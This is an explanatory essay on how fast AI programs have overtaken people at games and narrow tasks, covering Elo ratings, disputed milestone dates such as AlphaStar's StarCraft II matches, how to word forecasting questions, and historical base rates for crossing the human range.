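# How quickly machines overtake people at specific games and tasks, and how to forecast it

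## What it means for a machine to overtake people at a task

Computer programs have played games against people since the 1950s, and they now play draughts, chess, backgammon, Go and several kinds of poker better than anyone alive. Games are useful for comparing machines with people because their rules are fixed and their scoring is clear. The same comparison works in any *narrow domain*, meaning a single game or well-defined task with an agreed way to score performance. Sorting photographs into a fixed list of categories is a narrow domain, but teaching is not, because there is no agreed way to score it.

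A machine *overtakes* people when it performs better than a named group of people under stated conditions. Changing the group or the conditions can change whether the machine counts as having overtaken people. Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University, once beat Robert Hübner, then among the ten best chess players in the world, at blitz, where each side has only minutes for the whole game. The program was much weaker at ordinary speeds. In *The intelligent gamer*, Levy (1984) put the 1978 program at about 1850 on the US rating scale, where a master has at least 2200. Levy, a chess master, played it that August to settle a ten-year-old bet that no program would beat him, and won.

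People also vary widely in skill. The *human range* is the span of skill from a beginner to the best person alive. It is wide in chess, where, by Levy's figures, most grandmasters were rated 2500 or above and Bobby Fischer retired at 2780.

### Four thresholds

A program overtakes people at a task in stages. It may first beat a beginner, then a professional, then the best person alive, and finally every person every time. Forecasters have to specify which stage they are predicting.

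Go illustrates the differences between these claims. *Mastering Games with AI* (Allen, 2018) rates the best Go programs of 2014 as intermediate amateurs, good enough to play beginners but with no chance against professionals. A year later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, and in 2017 it beat the world champion Ke Jie 3–0. Even a program that beats champions may not beat every person every time. KataGo, a later, publicly available program, is far stronger than any professional by ordinary measures, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a strategy that a human expert can use to beat it consistently without a computer's help.

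In many games, no machine can beat every person every time. Draughts is a draw if both sides play perfectly, as the makers of the program Chinook proved in 2007, so the best a program can guarantee is never to lose. In backgammon, the dice will sometimes favour the weaker player however well the program plays. A more workable standard is that no way of playing would let a person come out ahead of the machine in the long run. Chinook has been proved to meet this standard. Cepheus, a 2015 program for limit hold'em (a form of poker with fixed bet sizes), also has a good claim to it, and *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a survey of how machines compare with people in five areas, calls it "unbeatable". For most tasks no such proof exists, and a long run of victories does not prove that no person could come out ahead.

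### Matches, ratings and benchmarks

The oldest way to compare a machine with a person is to have them play each other. On 15 July 1979, in Monte Carlo, the backgammon program BKG 9.8 beat the newly crowned world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 for a purse of $5,000. The score of a direct match needs no theory to interpret, but such matches are usually short. The program won four of the five games in this one, and the rest of its margin came from backgammon's doubling of stakes. Berliner, who wrote the program, analysed the moves afterwards and concluded in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (1980) that Villa was "certainly the better player" and that the program had had somewhat better dice. He also estimated that a good intermediate player would win so short a match against a world-class opponent about one time in three.

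A shared rating scale gets round the problem of short matches by pooling many games against many opponents. The usual scale is the *Elo rating*, a number for playing strength that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. The difference between two ratings gives the expected score between the two players:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Each 400-point increase in d multiplies the odds by ten.

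- For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, and 1/1.562 gives an expected score of 0.64.
- For 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, and 1/1.316 gives 0.76.
- For 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and 1/1.1 gives 0.91.

A player rated 200 points higher should therefore score about 76 points in 100 games, for example with 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a table with .64, .76 and .92 for the same three gaps. Its figure for 400 points differs slightly because the table follows a bell curve instead of the formula above.

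Ratings make it possible to place a program within the human range without arranging a match. Belle, the first program to earn a US master's rating, was rated 2203 in September 1983, according to Levy. That was 577 points below Fischer's final rating, so the formula gives Belle an expected score of about 0.035 per game against him, or three to four points in a hundred games.

The scale has no natural zero, however. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) notes that adding the same constant to every rating in a pool changes no predictions. Ratings from two pools are therefore comparable only if enough games link them. Allen compares the chess program Stockfish 9, rated about 3450, with the top human player, Magnus Carlsen, rated 2843. The formula converts the 607-point gap into an expected score of 0.97 for Stockfish. Stockfish is clearly stronger, but the 0.97 is much less certain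 because its rating came from a list of programs and Carlsen's from FIDE's list of people.

Many tasks have no opponent, so researchers compare programs with people on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test problems. A well-known example is ImageNet, a set of photographs that a program must sort into 1,000 categories. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives the human error rate as 5.1% and credits Microsoft with the first system to do better, at 4.94%, in February 2015. The margin was 0.16 percentage points, and around 6% of the dataset's labels are wrong. The survey calls a program "superhuman" only when its error rate falls to half the human rate, which a program achieved in 2017.

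A benchmark comparison between machines and people is only as reliable as its human score, which depends on who took the test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) lists common faults: small samples of whoever was available, different test items for people and machines, and no margin of error. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models build AI agents, has a human baseline, which is rare for benchmarks of its kind. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and both could use an AI coding assistant. On three of the tasks, the machine did no better than either person. A reader who assumed these people had worked without AI would underrate the machine.

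*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes the sounder procedure of testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and giving them the same instructions and tools as the machine. This should give a trustworthy figure for the average educated adult. The sample will almost certainly not include the best person in the world at the task, so researchers still have to test champions to show that a machine beats them.

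### How a game program chooses a move

Claude Shannon described the basic scheme for a chess program in 1950. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, and its own answers to those, building a branching tree of continuations in a process called *search*. Chess allows roughly 10^120 games, far too many to follow to the end, so the program stops at some depth and scores each position there by how promising it looks, which is called *evaluation*. It then works backwards through the tree, assuming that each side always picks the move that is best for itself, and plays the move that leads to the best result.

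Programs differ in how much they rely on search and on evaluation. Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine of the 1990s, searched 100 to 200 million positions a second and evaluated them using about 8,000 features, many of which its makers weighted by hand. Searching that extensively isn't feasible in backgammon, because two dice give 21 different rolls and a player can use each in about 20 ways, so the search tree has about 400 branches at every turn. Berliner's backgammon program did almost no searching and relied on evaluation instead.

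*Self-play*, in which a system learns from games against itself, largely replaced the slow work of tuning an evaluation by hand. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, learned this way in the early 1990s, adjusting its evaluation after each game to predict results better. It lost a 40-game match to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. DeepMind's AlphaZero later started with only the rules. According to Popular Science's *When it comes to board games, humans don’t stand a chance*, its training took about 13 days for Go and 9 hours for chess.

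KataGo combines all three ideas. Its neural network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses the probabilities to choose which continuations to explore and the estimates to evaluate the positions they lead to. During training, the network learns to imitate the moves that the search preferred and to predict who won each game of self-play. As the network improves, the search improves too, which gives the network better moves to imitate.

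The amount of search is adjustable, and Go researchers measure it in *visits*, the number of positions the program examines before each move. A claim that KataGo beats professionals is incomplete without the number of visits. Wang and colleagues rate the KataGo network they studied as comparable to a top-100 European player when it uses no search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits, and at 4,096 visits the program is much stronger than the best human players.

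### Average-case and worst-case strength

Suppose three people hold a rock-paper-scissors tournament. One always plays rock, one always paper and one always scissors. Each beats one rival and loses to the other, so each scores one half, and the Elo system gives all three the same rating. The Elo formula therefore predicts an even contest in every pairing, although the winner of each is certain. Game theorists call it *non-transitivity* when A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A.

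Now add a fourth player who chooses at random, with equal chances for rock, paper and scissors. This player also scores one half on average and earns the same rating as the rest. But the player who always chooses rock scores nothing against paper, while no opponent can hold the random player below one half in the long run. The two have equal *average-case strength*, which is how well a player does against ordinary opponents. They differ completely in *worst-case strength*, how well a player does against the opponent that suits it least. (Exploitability, a measure that later sections use, puts a number on how much such an opponent could gain.)

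A rating captures only average-case strength because it is based on games against whichever opponents happened to take part. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) quotes Elo's 1961 description of a rating as an estimate from a player's "performance in competition with other players". If the opponent who would trouble a player most never enters the pool, or plays only a few games in it, that opponent has little or no effect on the player's rating.

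Real games can have the same problem as rock-paper-scissors, though in a less extreme form. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites failures of transitivity among Go programs and in records of human chess. It also gives an example in which the order of strength is consistent but no set of Elo ratings fits all the results. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time, but under the Elo formula the first two results imply that A should score only about 57% against C.

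Wang and colleagues trained an opponent, an *adversarial policy*, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. This result is a counterexample to the argument, made by some researchers, that games like Go become more transitive at high levels of skill. KataGo's average-case strength is far beyond any person's, which supports forecasts about ratings or ordinary matches but not a forecast that no person will ever beat the program.

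### The first wins over champions

| Game | Date | First win |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | July 1979 | BKG 9.8 beat Luigi Villa 7–1 in an exhibition match |
| Othello | June 1980 (disputed) | The Moor won one tournament game against Hiroshi Inoue |
| Draughts | August 1994 (disputed) | Chinook took the title when Marion Tinsley resigned |
| Chess | May 1997 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 |
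| Go | 2016 (disputed) | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| Poker | 2017 (disputed) | Libratus beat four professionals at no-limit hold'em |

These rows record more than one kind of event, so a forecaster who wants to compare games should pick one definition of a win and redate the rows to match it. For example, the chess row gives the match reported in Plus' *Kasparov defeated!* (1997), but according to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the machine first won a single game against Kasparov at regular time controls in February 1996.

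Sources disagree about when The Moor won a game against Inoue, then the Othello world champion. Levy, whose company wrote The Moor, dates the game to 19 June 1981. *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program*, a report by the developer of a rival program in the same tournament, gives June 1980. The earlier date fits better, because the report says a later tournament took place in January 1981, and Inoue had lost the world title to Jonathan Cerf by the time it was written. Winning a single game is also a modest achievement. A program first won a full match against an Othello world champion in August 1997, when Logistello won all six games.

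In draughts, everyone agrees on the events. The program Chinook won two games against Tinsley in 1992 but lost the match. In April 1994 it beat Derek Oldbury, then the official human champion, by three wins to none with nine draws, in a test match whose score the two sides kept secret at the time. Schaeffer (2019), who led the Chinook project, recalls that Tinsley resigned a match against Chinook, and the title, on 18 August 1994 after six draws; the University of Alberta's *1994 Man vs. Machine World Championship* gives illness as the reason. Don Lafferty immediately challenged Chinook, which kept the title by tying a 20-game match, with one win each and 18 draws. Chinook first won a title match over the board in January 1995, when it beat Lafferty by one win with 31 draws, according to the University of Alberta's *Man vs. Machine World Championship*.

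The date when machines overtook people at Go depends on who counts as a champion. It is 2015 if Fan Hui's European title is enough, and 2017 if only Ke Jie's world title counts. Poker has many variants and no single champion. Polaris, which the University of Alberta developed in 2007, beat a team of six professionals well before Libratus had comparable success at no-limit hold'em. No program beat professionals at the popular six-player form until Pluribus in 2019.

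## Stating the question so that it can be settled

The question "When will machines beat people at this game?" cannot be answered until the person asking specifies which people the machine must beat and over how many games. The answer also depends on what the machine may perceive, how fast it may act, how much computing and practice it may use, whether its opponents may study it beforehand, and who judges the result. The disputed dates for draughts, Go and poker in the table above all depend on such choices.

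StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game made by Blizzard Entertainment, depends on every one of them. Two players each run an economy, raise an army and fight, acting continuously instead of taking turns. Each picks one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), and most professionals specialise in one. Players can see enemy units only when their own units are nearby, and the screen shows only part of the map at a time. Professionals make hundreds of actions a minute.

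DeepMind and Blizzard released research tools for StarCraft II in 2017. Their paper, *StarCraft II* (2017), defines the real challenge as beating the best players "on their own turf", working from the pixels on the screen under strict time limits. Later results met easier versions of that challenge.

### AlphaStar's first matches

DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch, a professional who plays as TLO, 5–0 on 12 December 2018. A week later it beat Grzegorz Komincz, who plays as MaNa, by the same score. DeepMind kept both results secret until 24 January 2019, when it published them in *AlphaStar* (2019).

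MaNa was a better test than TLO. MaNa specialised in Protoss, and DeepMind placed him among the ten strongest Protoss players. TLO was a top professional with Zerg but played these games as Protoss, his second race. Neither was world champion, and every game was Protoss against Protoss on a single map.

The professionals also had no chance to study their opponent. DeepMind had trained hundreds of versions of AlphaStar against each other and used a different one in each game, so a flaw that a player spotted in one game might not exist in the next. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, counts 11 versions across the two men's 11 games, including a game that MaNa played later.

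Each version had practised for up to 200 years of playing time, far more than any person could. A question can allow this or rule it out, and the choice can move the date by many years. Shortly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked AI researchers when a program would beat the best players after training on only as many games as those players had played. Grace and colleagues estimated that Lee had played 50,000 games and AlphaGo a hundred million. The median answer was 17.6 years.

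### The dispute over view and speed

AlphaStar received data on every visible unit on the map, while its opponents had to move a camera to see them. DeepMind argued that this mattered little. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions. Five days after the announcement, the company added that TLO's rapid-fire keys had inflated his figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

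Korzekwa, writing for the research group AI Impacts, checked what the players were doing when they were fastest. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 495 actions a minute over its busiest five seconds, and MaNa averaged 615 over his. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, when every command mattered.

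He then examined 15 replays of games between professionals. In combat they usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute, and he could not confidently say that any of them had exceeded 450. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 over five seconds of combat on six occasions. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed had substantially influenced the match. He separated combat from other activity by eye and says he is no expert at the game. His figures are therefore rough, but the gap is large enough to cast serious doubt on DeepMind's explanation.

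MaNa won the one game that he played live on 24 January, after finding a way of harassing AlphaStar that it handled badly. One game is not enough to tell why this version lost. It had to move a camera, which may have been the cause. DeepMind had also trained it for only seven days, half as long as the versions that beat MaNa in December, and in DeepMind's internal games, versions with about that much training lost 94% of the time to the later ones. Or all the versions may have had the same flaw, and MaNa needed six games to find it.

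### Anonymous play under tighter limits

DeepMind next entered AlphaStar on Blizzard's public European ladder, which ranks players and matches those of similar strength. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that under the new conditions AlphaStar played all three races, used a camera view, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It played under anonymous accounts against people who had agreed that they might face it.

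*AlphaStar* (2019), a second post by DeepMind, explains that one of these actions can combine a selection, a command and a target, which the game's counter records as up to three actions. The cap of 22 actions in five seconds is 264 a minute by DeepMind's count, but as many as 792 by the game's. Korzekwa found no peak above 380 in the ladder replays he looked at, so AlphaStar seems to have stayed far below the maximum. Still, a question that allows "300 actions a minute" without saying how to count them could have two different answers for the same game.

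The final version reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports 61 wins in 90 games against high-ranking opponents, a win rate of 68%, well short of AlphaStar's 10–0 record in December. Before the official results, Korzekwa estimated from replays and players' reports that the ladder version would not be the favourite in a rematch with TLO.

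Anonymity made the games more natural, but Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against people who played it repeatedly and looked for flaws. Some players had identified its accounts during earlier testing because three accounts had played exactly the same number of games.

People also disagreed about what the result meant. DeepMind considered the StarCraft II challenge complete. David Churchill, who researches StarCraft programs, told Nature that AlphaStar was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". TLO called the new conditions "very fair", but he had helped DeepMind set them and was a co-author of its paper. A question should therefore name a judge who has no stake in the answer.

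Canaan (2019) argues that no game allows a completely fair comparison, because AI systems differ too much from people in how they sense, think and act. That may be right, but a forecasting question can still be settled if everyone knows the conditions in advance, even if some people would have preferred different ones.

### One game, several dates

| Wording of the StarCraft II question | First result that meets it |
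|---|---|
| A program beats a professional in a match | 12 December 2018: TLO, 5–0 |
| A program beats a professional who is playing his main race | 19 December 2018: MaNa, 5–0 |
| A program with a camera and a cap on actions ranks in the top 1% of active players | August 2019: public ladder |
| A program beats a recent world champion in a match | Possibly November 2019: Serral, 4–1 |
| A program wins at least half its games against the best players, using only video of the screen | None known |

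The first wording is loose, but people use dates defined that loosely. When Korzekwa (2020) estimated how long programs had taken to pass through the human range at StarCraft, he put the start of superhuman play in 2018. The last wording is close to the one in the survey by Grace and colleagues, whose respondents gave a median forecast of six years from 2016. AlphaStar's victories did not meet that survey's standard.

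AlphaStar's match against Serral, the 2018 world champion, is hard to classify. Spectators at Blizzard's convention in November 2019 reported that it beat him 4–1, but that he could not use his own equipment or set up his usual keys. A question that required normal tournament conditions would exclude the match.

A later program, SCC, also beat strong professionals, winning 2–0 against each of two tournament champions, TIME and TooDming, in June 2020 (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020, *SCC*). However, it read the game's data directly instead of using a camera. It averaged around 400 actions a minute, with peaks below 1,000. All four games were Terran against Terran on the map it had trained on. These wins meet the first two wordings in the table but not the stricter ones.

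Researchers have since turned to other comparisons. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) calls playing a wide panel of humans perhaps the most informative test and the hardest to run, and uses seven computer opponents instead. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) tests language models against the game's built-in opponents and each other. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still presents AlphaStar as the milestone for StarCraft II.

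No program appears to have beaten the best players in a published match under limits like those on the ladder and ordinary tournament conditions. This is only weak evidence that no program could, because a laboratory that has stopped trying will not produce a win, however good its methods become. After the ladder results, David Silver, who co-led the project, indicated that DeepMind might stop there. Forecasters therefore have to decide whether they are predicting that a machine *could* win or that it *will* win in public.

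### The Atari milestone

Respondents to the 2016 survey judged the feasibility of milestones such as "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". A milestone counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to.

In 2020 DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard Atari benchmark. Katja Grace, who led the survey, then checked whether this met the milestone as worded.

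She first asked whether the human scores came from professional testers. They did for at least 49 of the games, and probably for the rest. Agent57 also seemed to use no game-specific knowledge, on a reasonable reading of that phrase. The word "all" was harder to interpret, because there are hundreds of games for the Atari 2600 alone, and Atari made other consoles.

Grace argued that success on the 57 games was good evidence about the others. The benchmark's makers had started with 381 games and narrowed them to 123 that met some practical conditions, such as having a single-player mode. They then picked 50 of the 123 at random. Suppose that six of the 123 were too hard for Agent57. The chance that a random draw of 50 would miss all six is

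(73/123) × (72/122) × (71/121) × (70/120) × (69/119) × (68/118) ≈ 0.04

The program would therefore probably have failed at few of the 123 games, unless its methods suited the chosen 50 unusually well. They may have, since researchers had been developing programs on those games for about eight years. The draw also provides no evidence about the games that failed the practical conditions, including those for two players only. Grace thought these problems were probably minor and judged it more likely than not that the milestone was now feasible.

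If "all Atari games" means the 57 in the benchmark, Agent57 reached the milestone in 2020. If it means every game for every Atari console, Agent57's result does not settle whether the milestone has been reached. The published median forecast was 8.8 years from 2016, or about 2025, which was about five years too late on the first reading but may have been too early on the second. Replacing "all Atari games" with "all 57 games in the standard benchmark" would have removed the ambiguity.

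### A checklist and a rewritten question

A forecaster can check a question against this list before putting a probability on it:

- **People:** Which players count, by title or ranking, and are they playing the form of the game they know best?
- **Games:** How many are there, and what score counts as a win?
- **Perception:** Does the machine get the same picture as a person, or data straight from the game?
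- **Speed:** What is the limit over a few seconds, and what counts as one action?
- **Resources:** Is there any limit on training or computing?
- **Study:** May opponents practise against the same version beforehand?
- **Judge:** Who decides, and from what evidence?
- **Deadline:** When does the question close, and what is the answer if nobody holds the match?

"When will AI beat the best humans at StarCraft II?" fails on every point. A better version would be:

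> Will a program win at least 40 of 60 public games of StarCraft II by 31 December 2030, playing 20 games against each of three people who have reached a world championship semi-final in the previous three years? The same version of the program must play every game, unchanged. It receives only the picture and sound that a player gets, and may give at most 30 commands in any five seconds, as recorded in the replay file and excluding camera movements. There is no limit on training or computing. The players choose the races and maps, use their own equipment, and may practise against the same version for a week beforehand. An independent tournament referee certifies the score and publishes the replays. If nobody completes such a match by the deadline, the answer is no.

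The limit of 30 commands equals 360 a minute, just above the range that Korzekwa usually found for professionals in combat. An evenly matched program would win 40 or more of 60 games less than 1% of the time. The wording allows the program perfect accuracy with the mouse, so someone who wants to know whether machines make better decisions would need to limit that too. The forecaster must also estimate the chance that anyone will organise the match, since the answer would be "no" if a very strong program existed but never played it.

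## How long it took in the past

Once a question's wording is fixed, a forecaster can ask how long similar tasks took. This gives a *base rate*, which is how often or how fast something happened in comparable past cases. AI Impacts, the group that analyzed AlphaStar's speed, has published how long programs took to go from entering the human range to reaching the top of it on each of six tasks.

| Task | Enters the human range | Reaches the top | Years |
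|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Draughts | 1956 to 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional level) | about 20 |
| Diagnosing diabetic retinopathy | 1996 (just below expert level) | 2016 | about 20 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The later dates mostly come from published matches and tests. The earlier dates are much less reliable, because few people measured programs that played like beginners.

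### How AI Impacts chose the dates

The chess dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), which puts a beginner's rating at about 800. The starting year, 1957, comes from an unsourced graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec that shows a program at about 800. Another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950. For the end, AI Impacts chose 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish list of chess computers and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. AI Impacts did not use 1997, because Deep Blue's win over Kasparov that year does not show that the machine would have earned a higher rating than his. Other choices of date give between 40 years (1957 to 1997) and 56 (1950 to 2006), so machines took decades to go from beginner level to passing the best human whichever dates are used.

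Arthur Samuel demonstrated his draughts program on television in February 1956, and the president of IBM correctly predicted that showing it to shareholders would raise the company's share price by 15 points. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) treats this as a weak sign that the program played at least as well as a beginner. The program had certainly passed that level by 1962, when it beat Robert Nealey, who won the Connecticut championship four years later. The 1994 date rests on Chinook's six draws with Tinsley, which AI Impacts takes to show only that the program was close to his level. Most of the dates come from Wikipedia, where AI Impacts found enough discrepancies to call its own data "somewhat unreliable".

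Go has no firm starting date. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, but nobody seems to have recorded how well it played. The estimates of how well early programs played in Grace (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, are informed guesses by a programmer who wrote a successful Go program and by the editors of a Go wiki. They suggest that programs were already better than beginners by 1987, and so took at least 30 years to cross the human range.

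Grace's argument for 2017 is more careful. AlphaGo's three wins over Ke Jie that May were too few to show that it was the stronger player. In October, however, DeepMind announced a version that had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100, which is odds of 89 to 11. Under the Elo formula, odds multiply along a chain of opponents, so the October version would have been the favourite against Ke if the May version had more than an 11% chance of beating him in each game. A player with only an 11% chance would win three games in a row about once in 750 attempts, so the condition almost certainly held. The argument assumes that strength at Go is transitive.

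*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) starts its count at the game's release in 1998. Private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs gave Korzekwa the impression that it was possible from then on to write one that beat a newcomer without access to hidden information. His end date is AlphaStar's disputed win over MaNa, which was in a different game, the sequel StarCraft II. His summary gives 21 years, although his dates are 20 years apart.

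ImageNet is the one quick case, in which programs crossed the human range in three years. Programs and people get five guesses at the category of each photograph. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five volunteers tried the task, and the median volunteer had an error rate of 19%. The best program of 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%, and AlexNet brought it down to 15.3% in 2012. The top of the human range is an error rate of 5.1%, achieved by the better of two people who had practised on a few hundred photographs. But no one practises sorting ImageNet photographs from childhood, as chess champions practise chess. The three years therefore cover the gap between a casual volunteer and someone with a little practice, which is probably much narrower than the gap between a beginner and a champion.

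Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye, which doctors diagnose from photographs. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson (2018) compared systems with doctors on sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes they detect, and specificity, the share of healthy eyes they clear. Fourteen ophthalmologists averaged 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The first automated system, in 1996, scored 88.4% and 83.5%, so it missed fewer cases than the doctors but raised more false alarms. In late 2016 a Google system scored 97.5% and 93.4%, about as well as the eight ophthalmologists in the same comparison. Johnson describes the interval as "around ten years", but the dates are 20 years apart. Programs also started near expert level, so this case doesn't show how long they take to get there from beginner level.

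### The argument for a fast crossing

Some writers expected machines to pass through the human range almost at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He argued that the brains of a "village idiot" and Einstein have the same parts and differ only in small adjustments, while a chimpanzee's brain is much further from both. On a scale of intelligence that included mice, chimpanzees and possible machines, the two would stand almost side by side, rather than at opposite ends as people tend to picture them.

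That essay is about the distance between designs, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to time in a 2015 talk, quoted in CSER's *Nick Bostrom TED talk*. He suggested that AI would need many years to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee's, and still more to reach the village idiot's. Then, "a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", a leading physicist.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* questions the inference that machines will cross the range of human ability quickly because human brains are similar. Every generation acquires harmful mutations, which could make people differ widely in ability even if they all share one design. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but that does not mean the machine was easy to build or would be easy to improve. Runners also have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest cover a mile about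 four times as fast as mediocre ones. In contrast, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *Discussion: How broad is the human cognitive spectrum?* cites a 1935 book by the psychologist David Wechsler, which reports that the best and worst of a thousand people often differ only two- or threefold on abilities with a natural unit. Neither comparison shows how much research it takes to get a machine from the bottom of the human range to the top.

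The case studies offer a more direct test of whether the human range is narrow. If it is, programs should spend much longer below it than inside it. In chess and StarCraft they seem to have spent no time below it, because the first programs could play at a beginner's level. In draughts they spent about five years below it and 33 to 38 years inside it, and in Go at most 19 years below it and more than 30 inside it. Only ImageNet fits the prediction. Researchers had worked on image classification for at least 14 years before a program matched the volunteers, and needed three more to match the trained annotator.

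Scott Alexander suggests an explanation for this difference in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). Evolution did not prepare people for chess, so a weak player may play almost as badly as possible, and the human range then starts near zero. Almost everyone sees well, so the human range on visual tasks would start high and be narrow. That fits the table, but Alexander gives driving as a counterexample. It depends on sight and movement, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have stalled for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

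No case in the table took moments, or even months. The games are strong evidence against a rapid crossing for skills that people acquire through long study, but they cannot show whether the same holds for general intelligence, which was Yudkowsky's subject. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated the distance, though he added that the step took less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years.

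*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) compares language models with groups of people on common scales built from many benchmarks. On tasks that require acting over many steps, the best models reached the level of a skilled generalist around summer 2026. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, which uses the same kind of scale, defines a skilled generalist as someone with advanced education in another field. On fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems), models had probably passed the average person but not the experts. If the trend stays linear, they will pass the top groups in 2027 and 2028, although four of the ten runs of the statistical model moved such dates by months to years. The climb from the average person to the top groups would then be much faster than it was in chess, though much slower than the few moments Bostrom described.

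### Recent crossings and saturated benchmarks

The shortest recent times come from difficult written tests. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) found that where models rose from well below expert level to expert level, the rise repeatedly took only one to two years. One example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023. People who had or were studying for doctorates in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes they later recognised. The best model at the time scored 39%, but newer models passed the experts within about a year.

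Another example is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Google DeepMind's systems earned 28 points out of 42 in 2024, a silver-medal score, but experts had to translate the problems into formal language and the systems ran for days. In 2025 a new system earned 35 points, a gold-medal score, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. But a silver medallist is already an exceptional young mathematician, so the progress made in that year covers only a small part of the human range, near the top.

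Other studies measure when a benchmark reaches *saturation*, meaning that the best systems score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) examines four benchmarks on which robots handle objects in simulation. Those that were hard at release saturated 7 to 21 months later. One set of tasks was already saturated at release. The newest benchmark, RoboDojo, was released in July 2026 and is not saturated yet. Yang and colleagues expect it to saturate around September 2027.

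Yang and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best control program has an expected score of at least 50% on 90% of the tasks. The tasks include putting a carrot on a plate and closing a drawer, which most people can nearly always do. The time a benchmark took to reach saturation therefore does not show how long robots took to match people.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use a definition that does not involve people at all. For each of 60 language-model benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the uncertainty in that gap:

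R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and n is the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use √n instead of n so that very large benchmarks do not dominate. For a test with 900 questions and scores of 0.90 and 0.86, the uncertainty is about 0.084, R is about 0.48, and the index is about 0.80. They count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation. Five models that all scored around 20% could also get a high index, although none would have mastered the test.

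Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7 or more. The share was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Many benchmarks saturate early while others remain unsaturated for years, so forecasters should not assume that every benchmark will saturate within the typical time.

### Why recent cases look faster

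Part of the contrast comes from measuring from a higher starting level. The chess figure begins with a program that played like a beginner, while GPQA's begins with a model that already answered 39% of graduate-level questions correctly. Older cases also look quick if one counts only the last stretch. Go programs went from no publicly known win over a professional on even terms to AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol in six months. AI Impacts estimates that programs took two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* to beating the best, but at least a decade to cross the whole human range. Progress from a higher starting level can still be slow, as it was for diabetic retinopathy, which took 20 years.

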